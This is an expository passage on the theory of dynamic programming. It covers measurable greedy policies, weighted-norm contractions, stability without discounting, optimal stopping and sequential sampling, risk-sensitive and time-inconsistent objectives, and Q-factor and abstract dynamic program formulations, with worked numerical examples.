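With infinitely many states, a rule that picks a best action in each state may not count as a policy. The value of an action usually involves an average of v over next period's states, and this average makes sense only if v is measurable, which roughly means that the event "v is at most c" has a probability for every number c. Sargent and Stachurski, in *Dynamic Programming Volume II*, therefore admit only measurable maps as policies. For example, if two actions are both best in every state, a rule that takes one of them on a non-measurable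 set of states and the other elsewhere always picks a best action, but it is not a policy.

If the set of actions is finite, we can solve this by numbering the actions and choosing, in each state, the best action with the lowest number. Finitely many inequalities between measurable functions determine the set of states where action k is among the best, so that set is measurable. It stays measurable when we remove the states where a lower-numbered action is also best. Every v in V therefore has a greedy policy, however many states there are.

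With infinitely many actions, there may be no measurable policy. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) points out that this can happen even when the set of feasible state-action pairs is a Borel set, meaning one built from open sets by countably many set operations. Randomizing does not help, because a measurable randomized policy exists only if a measurable deterministic one does. A theorem of Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski guarantees a measurable policy when Γ is measurable and every Γ(x) is closed.

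A greedy policy for v exists under two conditions that Sargent and Stachurski take from Berge's maximum theorem:

- Γ is continuous and each Γ(x) is compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded);
- B(x, a, v) is continuous in x and a together.

Continuity of Γ means the feasible set neither gains nor loses actions abruptly as the state changes. For example, the first condition holds when a saver with wealth w can consume any amount in [0, w]. When both conditions hold, Tv is also continuous.

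We can see what each requirement does by adding to the opening example an action ∞ that pays 1, and defining the distance between actions n and m as |1/n − 1/m|, with 1/∞ = 0. The set of actions is then compact, the reward is continuous, and ∞ is optimal. If ∞ pays 0 instead, the set is still compact, but the reward jumps at ∞ and there is again no optimal policy.

### Bounded rewards

Let V be the set of all bounded measurable functions. Suppose that B(x, a, v) is bounded over states and actions for each v and satisfies Blackwell's condition with some modulus below 1. Sargent and Stachurski then show that an optimal policy exists, that v* is the only solution to the Bellman equation, and that Bellman's principle holds.

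| Further assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | The main conclusions; value function iteration converges geometrically from every v in V; Howard and optimistic policy iteration converge |
| Γ continuous with compact values, and B continuous in (x, a) for every bounded continuous v | The main conclusions; v* is continuous; value function iteration converges geometrically from every bounded continuous v |
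| The same, with B continuous in (x, a) for every bounded measurable v | Howard and optimistic policy iteration converge as well |

Value function iteration requires weaker conditions than the other two algorithms because T maps bounded continuous functions to bounded continuous functions, so every iterate has a greedy policy. Policy iteration can produce a function without one, since a greedy policy may be discontinuous, its lifetime value may then be discontinuous too, and a discontinuous function may have no greedy policy.

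For example, let a saver with wealth 3 get utility c/(1 + c) from consuming c and carry 3 − c forward without interest. The future is worth 1 if tomorrow's wealth is above 1 and 0 otherwise, discounted by β = 0.9. As c rises toward 2, the total value approaches 0.67 + 0.9 = 1.57, but at c = 2 it drops to 0.67, so there is no best choice. If random income with a continuous density arrives before tomorrow, the saver's chance of ending up above 1 varies continuously with c, and a best choice exists. Models usually satisfy the last row of the table through this kind of randomness.

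The second row also gives conditions under which an optimal policy exists for the risk-sensitive objectives. Suppose the next state is f(x, a, ξ), where ξ is a random shock and f is continuous in x and a. Suppose also that rewards are bounded and continuous and that Γ satisfies the condition above. If the certainty equivalent is continuous, then B is continuous for every bounded continuous v. The entropic rule and conditional value at risk are continuous, but quantiles are not.

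Continuity in the state is not always necessary. For the CES aggregator, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show that an optimal policy exists if utility and the expected value of every bounded measurable function v are continuous in the action. The value function is then measurable but may be discontinuous in the state.

### Rewards without an upper bound

If rewards grow without limit, so does the value function, and the largest gap between two valuations may be infinite. The usual remedy measures gaps relative to a weight function ℓ(x), which is positive, bounded away from zero, and large where values are large:

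‖v − w‖_ℓ = sup over x of |v(x) − w(x)| / ℓ(x).

With ℓ(x) = 1 + x, for instance, the functions x and 2x on the positive numbers are at distance 1.

Let V be the set of nonnegative measurable functions for which v/ℓ is bounded. Sargent and Stachurski impose two conditions. For some λ below 1 and every κ ≥ 0,

B(x, a, v + κℓ) ≤ B(x, a, v) + λκℓ(x),

and for each v there are constants M and N with B(x, a, v) ≤ M + Nℓ(x) for every feasible action. The inequality is Blackwell's condition with ℓ in place of the constant 1, and the same argument shows that every policy operator contracts with modulus λ in the weighted norm. The results in the table then carry over, with "bounded" now meaning bounded relative to ℓ, if ℓ is also continuous in the last two rows. The error bounds change their meaning, though. After k rounds of value function iteration, the error at x is at most λᵏ‖v₀ − v*‖_ℓ ℓ(x),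 so the guarantee is weaker in states where values are large.

The inequality limits how fast the weight ℓ can grow. If expected future value enters B with discount factor β, and the expected weight next period is at most α times the current weight, then the modulus is λ = αβ. This must be below 1, so α must be below 1/β. A faster-growing ℓ covers more reward functions but raises λ. Suppose the state is at least 1 and grows by 5 percent a period, with β = 0.9. Then λ is 0.945 for ℓ(x) = x, 0.992 for x², and 1.042 for x³, where the method fails. No better method exists for rewards of x³, because their discounted sum is infinite.

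*Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) treats a problem in which the controller's actions both steer a system and reveal its unknown parameters. With the weight chosen there, the expected weight next period equals today's weight whatever the controller does, so the weighting does not raise the modulus above the discount factor.

For optimal savings, wealth next period is R(w − c) + y, where c is consumption and y is random income with a continuous density. The aggregator is

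B(w, c, v) = u(c) + β E[v(R(w − c) + y)].

Utility u is continuous, increasing and nonnegative but may be unbounded. Sargent and Stachurski build the weight from a saver who never consumes. Let W₀ = w and W_{t+1} = RW_t + Y_{t+1}, and set

ℓ(w) = E Σ_t δᵗ u(W_t)

for some δ between β and 1 that makes the sum finite. No feasible plan can raise wealth above W_t. Splitting off the first term gives ℓ(w) = u(w) + δE[ℓ(Rw + y)], so E[ℓ(Rw + y)] is at most ℓ(w)/δ. Since ℓ is increasing, consumption can only lower next period's weight. Adding κℓ to v therefore raises B by at most (β/δ)κℓ(w), and the modulus is β/δ.

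The upper limit on δ depends on the return R and on how fast u grows. Take β = 0.9 and R = 1.05. If u(c) = 2√c, then u(W_t) grows at about the rate √1.05, so any δ below 0.976 will do, and the modulus can be as low as about 0.922. If u(c) = c, δ must be below 0.952, and the modulus can be as low as about 0.945. At R = 1.12, no δ above β works for linear utility. The problem then has no finite value, because wealth grows faster than discounting reduces its value and consuming later is always better. Square-root utility still works, with a modulus just above 0.952.

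The approach suits rewards that are bounded below. Adding a constant to utility does not change the optimal policies, so the approach also covers 2(√c − 1). Logarithmic utility is harder because it falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) handles a growth model with logarithmic utility and capital k by using the weight 1 + |ln k| and a condition on how fast the expected weight can grow. However, the bounds must hold for every feasible action. Consuming almost nothing makes the reward arbitrarily negative, and investing almost nothing makes next period's weight arbitrarily large. The argument therefore requires excluding such actions first, for example by making the controller consume and invest at least a fixed fraction of output.

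### Global stability in place of contraction

Some problems without discounting have no contraction to exploit. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang prove the main conclusions for infinite problems from four conditions. They state them for a controller who minimizes costs, so a greedy policy minimizes B, and T takes the minimum:

- every v in V has a greedy policy;
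- the problem is globally stable;
- some b in V satisfies b ≤ T_σ b for every policy σ;
- every decreasing sequence in V that has a lower bound in V has an infimum in V.

Value function iteration, Howard policy iteration and optimistic policy iteration then all converge to v* from any v with Tv ≤ v. Global stability requires only state-by-state convergence, with no common rate needed across states. T itself is not assumed to be stable.

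The last two conditions replace the counting of policies. Let v be the lifetime cost of any policy. Since the policy operators are stable and b ≤ T_σ b, b lies below every lifetime cost. Since Tv ≤ v, the iterates Tⁿv decrease, and they stay above b, so they have an infimum v̄ in V, with Tv̄ ≤ v̄. Let σ be greedy for v̄. Then T_σ v̄ ≤ v̄, and stability gives v_σ ≤ v̄. Also, Tⁿv ≤ T_σⁿv for every n, and the right-hand side converges to v_σ, so v̄ ≤ v_σ. Hence v̄ = v_σ, and Tv̄ = T_σ v_σ = v_σ = v̄, so v̄ solves the Bellman equation. The rest follows as in the finite case.

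The completeness condition is usable because it concerns only sequences. Bounded measurable functions satisfy it under the pointwise order, but an uncountable family of them can have a pointwise infimum that is not measurable. For example, let E be a non-measurable set and, for each point y in E, take the function that is 0 at y and 1 everywhere else. Each function is measurable, but their infimum is 0 on E and 1 elsewhere. Since a problem can have uncountably many policies, one has to prove that v* is measurable.

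An earlier theorem of Stachurski and Sargent used order stability and also required each policy operator to preserve limits of monotone sequences. Ordinary averaging can violate that requirement when V contains only bounded continuous functions. In practice one usually checks order stability by proving global stability, and the new theorem shows that the additional requirement is then unnecessary. A 2017 paper by Bertsekas also based results on stable policy operators. Unlike the new theorem, its results for the two policy iteration algorithms assume a form of continuity of the one-step operator and require v* to lie in the class of functions from which iterates converge.

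### Stopping without discounting

The main application is a controller who watches a random process and decides when to stop. Stopping in state x costs e(x), continuing costs c(x), and the Bellman equation is

g(x) = min{e(x), c(x) + E[g(x′)]}.

Both costs are nonnegative, bounded and measurable, and the state space can be any measurable space. If e(x) ≤ c(x), stopping costs no more than continuing for one more period, so the controller may as well stop. Peng, Stachurski and Yang consider only policies that stop in all such states. Let τ̄ be the first time the process reaches one of them. They assume that τ̄ is finite with probability one from every starting state, and that the expected sum of continuation costs before τ̄ is bounded by the same constant for all starting states. Both assumptions hold if the expected value of τ̄ is bounded uniformly across starting states, though this is not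 necessary.

Under these assumptions the four conditions hold. The zero function serves as b, and the greedy policy stops whenever e(x) is at most the cost of continuing. For stability, suppose two valuations of the future differ by at most D. After n applications of T_σ, they differ at x by at most D times the probability that the process started at x is still running after n periods. That probability tends to 0 for each x.

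The assumption excludes processes that the controller can continue at zero cost. If c = 0 and e = 1 everywhere, no state forces a stop, and the only equation for the cost of never stopping is g = E[g(x′)], which every constant function solves.

One of their examples shows how little uniformity the theorem needs. The state k is a nonnegative whole number that falls by 1 each period until it reaches 0. Stopping costs 1, except at 0, where it is free, and continuing from k costs 2⁻ᵏ. The optimal policy is to wait for 0, at a total cost of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, but the wait takes k periods, so its length has no upper bound across states. If the initial valuation of every state is raised from 0 to 0.1, the difference disappears at state k after k + 1 applications of the operator, but after n applications it is still 0.1 at every state above n. No power of the operator is therefore a contraction in the largest-gap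 norm or in any norm equivalent to it.

A weighted norm does work for this example. With ℓ(k) = 2ᵏ, each step moves to a state with half the weight, so the modulus is ½. But a weight can work only if the probability that the process is still running falls geometrically. This condition fails if we add a starting state from which continuing costs 0.5 and the process jumps to k with probability proportional to 1/k². The assumptions of the stopping theorem still hold, but the weight would have to grow geometrically in k, so its expected value after the jump would be infinite.

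### How many samples to take

Sequential analysis, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, asks when to stop collecting evidence. A decision-maker draws independent samples from one of two probability densities, f₀ or f₁, without knowing which. The state is π, the current probability that f₁ is correct. Accepting f₀ when f₁ is true costs L₀, accepting f₁ when f₀ is true costs L₁, and each further sample costs c. All three numbers are positive, and nothing is discounted:

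g(π) = min{πL₀, (1 − π)L₁, c + E[g(π′)]}.

This is a stopping problem with e(π) = min{πL₀, (1 − π)L₁}. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* shows that the main conclusions hold, and that all three algorithms converge, whenever f₀ and f₁ differ on a set of positive measure. Stopping is certain once π is at most c/L₀ or at least 1 − c/L₁, so it remains only to bound the expected time until that happens. The belief π has no tendency to rise or fall on average. While sampling continues, each observation moves it by at least some fixed amount δ in mean square. Because π stays between 0 and 1, the expected squared distance it has travelled is at most 1, and so the expected number of samples is at most 1/δ. The paper gives

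δ = (c²/(L₀L₁))² ∫ (f₁ − f₀)²/(f₀ + f₁) dz,

which is positive if the densities differ.

The bound is very loose, but this doesn't affect the proof. Let L₀ = L₁ = 10 and c = 1. On the interval [0, 1], let f₁ be 1.5 on the left half and 0.5 on the right, and let f₀ be the reverse. The integral is ½, so the bound is 20,000 samples. Each sample multiplies or divides the odds of f₁ by 3, and starting from π = 0.5 the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.9 after 3.2 samples on average. From the same starting belief, the optimal policy takes only one sample and accepts whichever density is higher there, for an expected total loss of 1 + 0.25 · 10 = 3.5, compared with 5 for deciding without sampling.

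The paper leaves two problems open. The first is how to handle unbounded costs, such as stopping costs or tolls with no upper limit. Weighted function spaces may help, provided that they do not bring back the uniform bounds that the approach avoids. The second is which results still hold when only some members of V have greedy policies, as can happen with infinitely many actions. There is a partial answer under contraction (second row of the table above), where an optimal policy exists and value function iteration converges if greedy policies exist for bounded continuous functions. There is no comparable result without contraction.

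### Results in ordered vector spaces

Stachurski and Peng had found other replacements for contraction a year earlier. The difficulty was that policy operators can have properties that T lacks, such as concavity, which is why Ren and Stachurski had to pair maximization with convex aggregators. Stachurski and Peng place conditions only on the policy operators and obtain a fixed point of T from the monotonicity of T and the completeness of V. This allows maximization with concave operators, provided that every v in V has a greedy policy.

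The result for the concave case takes V to be the interval [0, b] for a positive function b. Each T_σ must be concave, preserve limits of increasing sequences, and have no fixed point on the lower boundary of V. For bounded measurable functions, with b bounded away from zero, this boundary consists of the functions in V whose infimum is 0. The boundary condition rules out the aggregator √v, which has 0 as a fixed point, but allows √v + 0.01. It is weaker than the condition in Du's theorem, which requires T_σ0 to be at least a fixed fraction of b. For example, suppose state 1 has reward 0 and leads to state 2, which has reward 1 and leads back to itself, with β = 0.9. Then T_σ0 is (0, 1), which violates Du's condition, but the only fixed point is (9, 10), which is not on the boundary.

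They apply this result to risk-sensitive preferences whose discount factor varies with the state and sometimes exceeds 1. With θ < 0, the aggregator is concave. Rewards lie between two positive constants, and the discount factors meet Stachurski and Zhang's condition of eventual discounting. They take b to be the value of a risk-neutral controller who always receives the highest reward.

For linear problems, T_σ v = r_σ + K_σ v, the condition is that a single function e and a single number ρ < 1 satisfy |r_σ| ≤ e and K_σ e ≤ ρe for every policy σ. This is a weighted contraction condition with e as the weight. A third result requires |T_σ v − T_σ w| ≤ K|v − w|, where K is linear, may depend on σ, and satisfies Kⁿ|v − w| → 0 in order. For bounded measurable functions, it is enough that a decreasing sequence of functions with pointwise limit 0 dominates Kⁿ|v − w|.

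This third result also covers stopping without discounting. Let w(x) be the largest stopping cost plus the expected continuation costs before τ̄. Every policy operator maps the interval [0, w] into itself, and the decreasing sequence is the probability that the process is still running after n periods. The 2026 theorem needs neither the interval nor the linear bound, so v* is the only solution among all bounded nonnegative measurable functions, not just those below w.

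### One value function, several optimal policies

All these theorems guarantee that v* is unique, but none guarantees a unique optimal policy. In the gamble example with β = 0.9, if the probability of reaching g is 0.5 instead of 0.6, playing safe for ever is worth 10 and gambling is worth 1 + 0.9 · 0.5 · 20 = 10. The value function is unique, with v*(s) = 10, v*(g) = 20 and v*(b) = 0, but both policies are optimal, even though playing safe gives a reward of 1 in every period and gambling ends in b half the time.

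By Bellman's principle, the optimal policies are exactly those that pick a maximizer of B(x, a, v*) in each state, so the optimal policy is unique exactly when every state has a single maximizer. If there are ties, any way of breaking them gives an optimal policy with the same lifetime value. In the original gamble, with probability 0.6, v*(s) is 11.8, while playing safe once and then gambling is worth 1 + 0.9 · 11.8 = 11.62, so gambling is the only optimal choice.

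In finite problems, small changes in the rewards or probabilities can break such ties, but they don't remove a strict gap. For example, a probability of 0.501 makes gambling strictly better. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) establishes a similar result for Markov decision processes with long-run average rewards, where uniqueness is harder to check because a policy must also lead to a single recurring set of states. Its test computes an optimal policy by policy iteration, confirms that the policy has this property, and checks that every other action is strictly worse.

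With a continuum of actions, one can often rule ties out in advance. Sargent and Stachurski start from the weighted-contraction setting with a continuous Γ, compact sets Γ(x) and a continuous B. They add the following conditions:

- the states and the actions form convex sets, and so do the feasible pairs (x, a);
- B(x, a, v) is concave in (x, a) whenever v is concave;
- B(x, a, v) is strictly concave in a, for every state x and every concave v.

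Then v* is concave, and the optimal policy is unique and continuous.

To see that v* is concave, let v be concave, and let a₀ and a₁ be best actions at x₀ and x₁. The average of the two actions is feasible at the average of the two states, and by concavity of B its value there is at least the average of Tv(x₀) and Tv(x₁). The same holds for any other weights, so Tv is concave. Value function iteration from a concave function therefore produces only concave functions, and their limit v* is concave too. A strictly concave function has at most one maximizer, so the optimal policy is unique. To see that the policy is continuous, suppose states xₙ converge to x. By compactness, the best actions at xₙ have limit points, and by continuity every limit point is a best action at x. Since x has only one best action, the best actions at xₙ converge to it.

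In the savings problem, the pairs (w, c) with 0 ≤ c ≤ w form a convex set, and next period's wealth is linear in w and c. Strictly concave utility, such as 2√c, is therefore enough for a unique, continuous consumption rule. With linear utility, B is concave but not strictly concave, so the theorem does not rule out several optimal consumption levels at the same wealth.

A finite set with more than one action is not convex. When states form an interval and there are two actions, any policy that uses both is discontinuous. For example, an unemployed worker may receive any wage offer in an interval and must accept or reject it. If offers are independent over time, the value of rejecting does not depend on the current offer, while the value of accepting rises with it. If the two values cross, the worker is indifferent at exactly one wage, so there are two optimal policies, which differ only at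 that wage.

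## Objectives outside the framework

The mean minus a multiple of the variance can violate monotonicity, as an earlier section showed, and when it does, the definition of a recursive decision process excludes it. For example, a controller who maximizes the mean minus the variance values an even chance of 0 or 10 at 5 − 25 = −20, below the value of a guaranteed 0, even though the gamble never yields less than 0.

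### When a better future lowers today's value

Suppose a fair coin toss leads from "start" to "up" or "down". In "down" the problem ends with a payoff of 0. In "up" the controller chooses a payoff of 0 or 10, and the problem ends. The value of "start" is the mean minus the variance of next period's value.

| Policy | Value at "start" | Value at "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take 10 | −20 | 10 |

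Neither policy is best in both states, so there is no optimal policy. The Bellman equation has one solution, −20 at "start" and 10 at "up", which is the value function of "take 10". Starting from "take 0", Howard policy iteration switches to "take 10" and lowers the value of "start" by 20.

Both policy operators are globally stable, since two applications of either one give the exact lifetime values from any starting valuation, so instability does not cause the failure. The proof of the stability theorem fails where it uses monotonicity. Let v be the lifetime value of "take 0" and T_τ the operator of "take 10". Then v ≤ T_τ v, as the proof requires, but the next step, T_τ v ≤ T_τ² v, would require 0 ≤ −20 at "start", which is false. A Bellman equation assumes that the best continuation from each future state is also the best from today's point of view, which need not be true without monotonicity.

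The stability theorem still applies when the penalty on variance is small enough. Under the rule "mean minus κ times variance", raising outcome i, which has probability pᵢ, changes the result at the rate pᵢ[1 − 2κ(zᵢ − mean)]. This rate is nonnegative as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2κ). If rewards lie between 0 and (1 − β)M, let V hold the functions between 0 and M and take κ ≤ 1/(2M). Then the additive aggregator is monotone and maps V into itself, and because the rates add up to 1, it also contracts with modulus β. In the gamble example M is 20, so κ can be as high as 0.025. At that level the lottery between 20 and 0 is worth 12 − 0.025 · 96 = 9.6, and the controller chooses the safe option. With the same rewards, the upper limit on κ falls as the controller becomes more patient, reaching 0.0025 at β = 0.99.

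Even when B is monotone in the values of future states, a controller can prefer a plan that gives less consumption in every outcome. The Epstein–Zin controller who preferred an early coin toss gave it a value of 1.6 tomorrow, against 1.37 for a late toss. If tomorrow's consumption under the late toss rises from 1 to 1.2, its value rises only to 1.48. The controller still prefers the early toss, even though the late one now gives more consumption tomorrow and the same afterwards, however the coin lands. Bommier and colleagues studied recursive preferences that never rank plans this way and, as Haskell (2026) notes in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, found that few certainty equivalents produce them.

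### The risk of the total return

So far every risk-sensitive controller has applied a certainty equivalent in each period to the value of the next state. One could instead apply it once, to the whole discounted return. For the entropic rule the objective is then

(1/θ) ln E exp(θ Σ_t β^t r_t).

The two versions lead to different behaviour in the gamble example at θ = −0.05. The period-by-period controller values the lottery between 20 and 0 at 9.54, which is less than 10, so it plays safe forever.

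A controller who plays safe until period t and then gambles ends up with a total of 10 + 9β^t with probability 0.6 and 10 − 9β^t with probability 0.4. The entropic equivalent of this total is:

| Period of the gamble | Certainty equivalent of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.80 |
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 10.32 |
| 8 | 10.41 |
| 12 | 10.35 |
| 20 | 10.19 |
| never | 10 |

The best plan is to play safe in periods 0 to 7 and gamble in period 8, which beats gambling in period 7 by less than 0.001. Gambling at t raises the mean of the total by 1.8β^t and adds a variance penalty of roughly 1.94β^(2t), so waiting shrinks the penalty faster than the gain. No stationary policy on the original three states can follow this plan, because it plays safe in state s in period 7 and gambles in the same state in period 8.

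### A recursion on a larger state

A recursion does exist if the state includes the risk parameter. Let w(x, θ) be the best value from state x with parameter θ. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, use the equation

w(x, θ) = max over a of { r(x, a) + (1/θ) ln Σ_x′ exp(θβ w(x′, βθ)) P(x, a, x′) }.

The last term is β times the entropic equivalent of w(·, βθ) under the parameter βθ. The total-return controller therefore behaves like a period-by-period controller whose θ is multiplied by β every period. In the gamble example, θ starts at −0.05 and reaches −0.0239 in period 7 and −0.0215 in period 8. Gambling becomes optimal once θ is above about −0.0237, which first happens in period 8.

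With the pairs (x, θ) as states, this is an ordinary RDP, and Blackwell's condition holds with modulus β. From a given θ, only the values θ, βθ, β²θ and so on occur, so there are countably many states, and the theorem for bounded rewards and finitely many actions gives an optimal policy. That policy is stationary in (x, θ) but depends on the date when written in terms of x alone.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that every finite problem has an optimal policy that uses one fixed rule from some period on. They first show that a single stationary policy is optimal for every θ close enough to zero. This is because there are only finitely many stationary policies to compare, and the difference between the values of any two is an analytic function of θ, so it cannot keep changing sign near zero. Since β^t θ tends to zero, it eventually becomes small enough for that stationary policy to be optimal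 from then on. The result fails for some problems with infinitely many states.

Among policies with the highest mean return, the stationary policy that is optimal near θ = 0 has the smallest second moment, with remaining ties broken by the largest third moment, and so on. In the version of the gamble where both policies were worth 10, it is the safe policy.

One of their numerical examples repeats a lottery with a prize of 7 every two periods, with β = 0.95 and θ = −1. Before each draw, the controller can pay 1 for an 80 percent chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50 percent chance, or receive 1 and have a 20 percent chance. The best plan is to receive 1 in each of the first four lotteries and pay 1 in every later one. This plan is worth about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy.

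Without discounting, θ does not shrink and the difficulty disappears. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that a stationary policy is optimal for the entropic rule applied to an undiscounted total if the process is transient, roughly meaning that it eventually stops. The same holds for entropic value at risk, a measure whose entropic parameter is chosen as part of the objective. They conclude that the total-reward criterion may be preferable to discounting for much of risk-averse reinforcement learning.

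### Conditional value at risk of the total

Conditional value at risk needs a different extra coordinate. For a return Z and a level α,

CVaR(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E max(η − Z, 0) }.

For a fixed target η, the controller only has to minimize the expected shortfall below η, which is an expected value. Let y be the amount that the remaining rewards must reach, measured in today's units. It starts at η, and after a reward r it becomes (y − r)/β. The smallest expected shortfall W satisfies

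W(x, y) = min over a of β Σ_x′ W(x′, (y − r(x, a))/β) P(x, a, x′).

One solves this recursion for every y and then picks the best starting value η. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives a similar construction with two extra coordinates, one for accumulated wealth and one between 0 and 1 for the discounting so far. The second is unnecessary for CVaR, because multiplying every shortfall by the same factor does not change which action is best. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls this property scaling indifference and notes that the entropic and mean–variance rules lack it. For the entropic rule, the shrinking θ carries the same information as the discounting coordinate.

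The device also handles the mean minus the variance of the total, because

E[Z] − Var(Z) = max over η of E[Z − (Z − η)²].

For a fixed η, the right-hand side is again an expected value, and the problem is monotone. In the coin-toss problem above, the best target is η = 0. With this target, taking 10 in "up" scores 10 − 100 = −90 and taking 0 scores 0, so the controller takes 0 and "start" is worth 0 instead of −20.

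*Decoupling Time and Risk* extends the approach to non-geometric discount functions. The one-period discount factor then varies with the date, and so do the Bellman operator and the optimal policy. With a finite horizon, one can still work backwards from the last period.

### Time consistency

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* defines a problem as time-consistent if the original plan remains optimal when the problem is solved again later, after some of the uncertainty has resolved. Objectives applied to the total return may not be time-consistent. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) calls such objectives static, and calls measures that account for the order of events dynamic.

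Suppose a fair coin toss pays 0 or 10, and the controller then chooses between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The objective is the CVaR of the undiscounted total at α = 0.5, which is the mean of the worst half of the outcomes. That half is exactly the case in which the coin pays 0, so the best plan is to gamble after a loss, for a CVaR of 6. But a controller who has lost and then applies CVaR at α = 0.5 afresh values the gamble at 0.1 · 10/0.5 = 2 and takes the 4. After a win, the choice does not affect the original objective, even if the controller takes nothing instead of 4, because those outcomes never enter the worst half.

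The enlarged state removes the reversal only if the later controller keeps the original target. Here the target η is 10, so the remaining gap is 10 after a loss and 0 after a win.

With the entropic rule, the inconsistency comes from resetting θ. A controller in the gamble example who resets θ to −0.05 in period 8 will plan to wait eight more periods, and will keep postponing forever, receiving 10 instead of 10.41. If θ keeps shrinking as in the recursion, the plan never changes, because for a fixed θ the entropic equivalent of a total equals the entropic equivalent of its later conditional equivalents. This reconciles the claim by Bäuerle and colleagues that entropic utility is strongly time-consistent with the caution in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) that applying a risk measure to the discounted total may give plans that are not time-consistent.

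One practical reason to use the recursive objective, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* points out, is that it guarantees a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) argues mainly that the expected utility of a discounted total represents attitudes to risk poorly, and that applying a risk measure in every period overcomes this. The gamble shows one reason to agree. The lottery is the same in periods 0 and 8, yet a total-return controller who avoids it in one accepts it in the other.

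However, a risk measure applied to the total is easier to interpret, as *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* acknowledges. A pension fund that cares about the worst 10 percent of final outcomes can set α = 0.1 and know what it means. The recursive version can't be interpreted this way. If the controller in the coin-toss example gambles after a loss, period-by-period CVaR at α = 0.5 values the plan at 2, which is the average over the worst quarter of totals, not the worst half.

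The choice depends on whether the controller will later keep to a target set earlier. A fund with a written mandate might. Someone who judges each new situation afresh by the same standard will not carry out the total-return plan.

### Preferences that depend on the past

In these problems the modeller knew which coordinate to add. Haskell instead derives the coordinate from preferences that may depend on the entire history of states and consumption, in a setting with a finite horizon and finitely many physical states.

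Two histories count as equivalent if they satisfy three conditions:

- they end in the same physical state;
- the decision-maker is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both;
- they remain equivalent after any common consumption choice and any common next state.

The new state is the equivalence class, which consists of the physical state plus what Haskell calls preference memory. The third condition ensures that one can update the class without the full history.

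Habit formation is a simple case. Let utility depend on consumption minus a habit z, and let z move each period to the average of its old value and current consumption. Someone who starts with a habit of 4 and consumes 2 and then 8 ends with a habit of 5.5, as does someone who starts with the same habit and consumes 6 in both periods. If their physical states agree, the two have the same preferences over everything that follows, so z can replace the list of past consumption.

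Under six axioms and a richness condition on certainty equivalents, Haskell proves that the preferences have a recursive form on this state, with a time aggregator and a certainty equivalent that may both depend on the memory. This is the coarsest state that supports a recursion for the same utilities. If the feasible actions depend only on the enlarged state and vary continuously with it, the Bellman recursion holds, and a policy that solves it is optimal among all policies that use the full history.

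One of the axioms, dynamic consistency, requires that if one continuation is at least as good as another in every state that may occur tomorrow, it is also at least as good today. This is the monotonicity of B expressed in terms of preferences. The axiom excludes the mean–variance controller of the coin-toss problem and the controller who resets CVaR after a loss, so enlarging the state does not help with either.

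Under further conditions, the memory splits into a part that affects beliefs and a part that affects tastes. Haskell also gives an example where it does not. An anxious person's estimate of the chance of disaster rises after each disaster, and the anxiety is unpleasant in itself. An observer who sees only the person's choices may be unable to tell pessimism from the direct unpleasantness of worrying.

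### A maximum inside the expectation

The Q-factors of the first section have a Bellman equation with the maximum inside the sum:

q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β Σ_x′ max over a′ of q(x′, a′) · P(x, a, x′).

This form suits a learner who doesn't know the transition probabilities P, because choosing an action in state x only requires comparing the numbers q(x, a), whereas choosing with a value function v also requires P.

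Economists who estimate models from data use a similar form, which goes back to John Rust's work of 1987. The decision-maker sees a shock e before acting, and g(x, a) is the expected value of what follows action a:

g(x, a) = Σ_x′ P(x, a, x′) E max over a′ of { r(x′, a′, e′) + β g(x′, a′) }.

Making the shock part of the state turns this into an RDP. With 100 states, 2 actions and 50 possible shocks, the value function has 5,000 entries, while g has 200. The averaging also removes kinks. For instance, max{e + d, 0} has a kink as a function of d, but its average over e uniform on [−1, 1] is (1 + d)²/4 for d between −1 and 1.

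The abstract dynamic programs (ADPs) of Stachurski and Sargent cover both forms without rearranging them. An ADP needs only a partially ordered set V and one order-preserving map T_σ from V to itself per policy, so the other definitions refer only to the order:

- a policy σ is greedy for v if T_τ v ≤ T_σ v for every policy τ;
- the Bellman operator sends v to the least upper bound of the T_σ v;
- an optimal policy is one whose fixed point v_σ lies above all the others.

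For Q-factors, V is the set of functions of (x, a), and T_σ replaces the maximum with q(x′, σ(x′)). A greedy policy picks, in each x′, an action that maximizes q(x′, ·). Since the probabilities are nonnegative, this policy maximizes the sum for every pair (x, a) at once, so the least upper bound over policies has the maximum inside the sum.

The proof of the stability theorem compares valuations only by their order, so it also holds for any ADP that has finitely many policies, is order stable, and has a greedy policy for every v. Stachurski and Sargent apply this to Rust's equation with a certainty equivalent in place of the sum over x′. If adding a constant λ ≥ 0 to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by at most λ, an optimal policy exists and Howard policy iteration finds it in finitely many steps. Entropic and quantile certainty equivalents satisfy this condition. Stachurski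 and Peng study Q-factors with quantile preferences and show that value and policy iteration converge, a step toward Q-learning with quantiles.

In the same paper, Stachurski and Sargent value a firm that may exit at the start of each period. The value functions are integrable, and two of them count as equal if they differ only on a set of measure zero. The value at a single state is therefore not defined, and neither is B(x, a, v), but the operators are still well defined. All three algorithms converge if the spectral radius of the discounting operator is below 1. Under mild conditions, the problem is not well-posed if the spectral radius is 1 or more.

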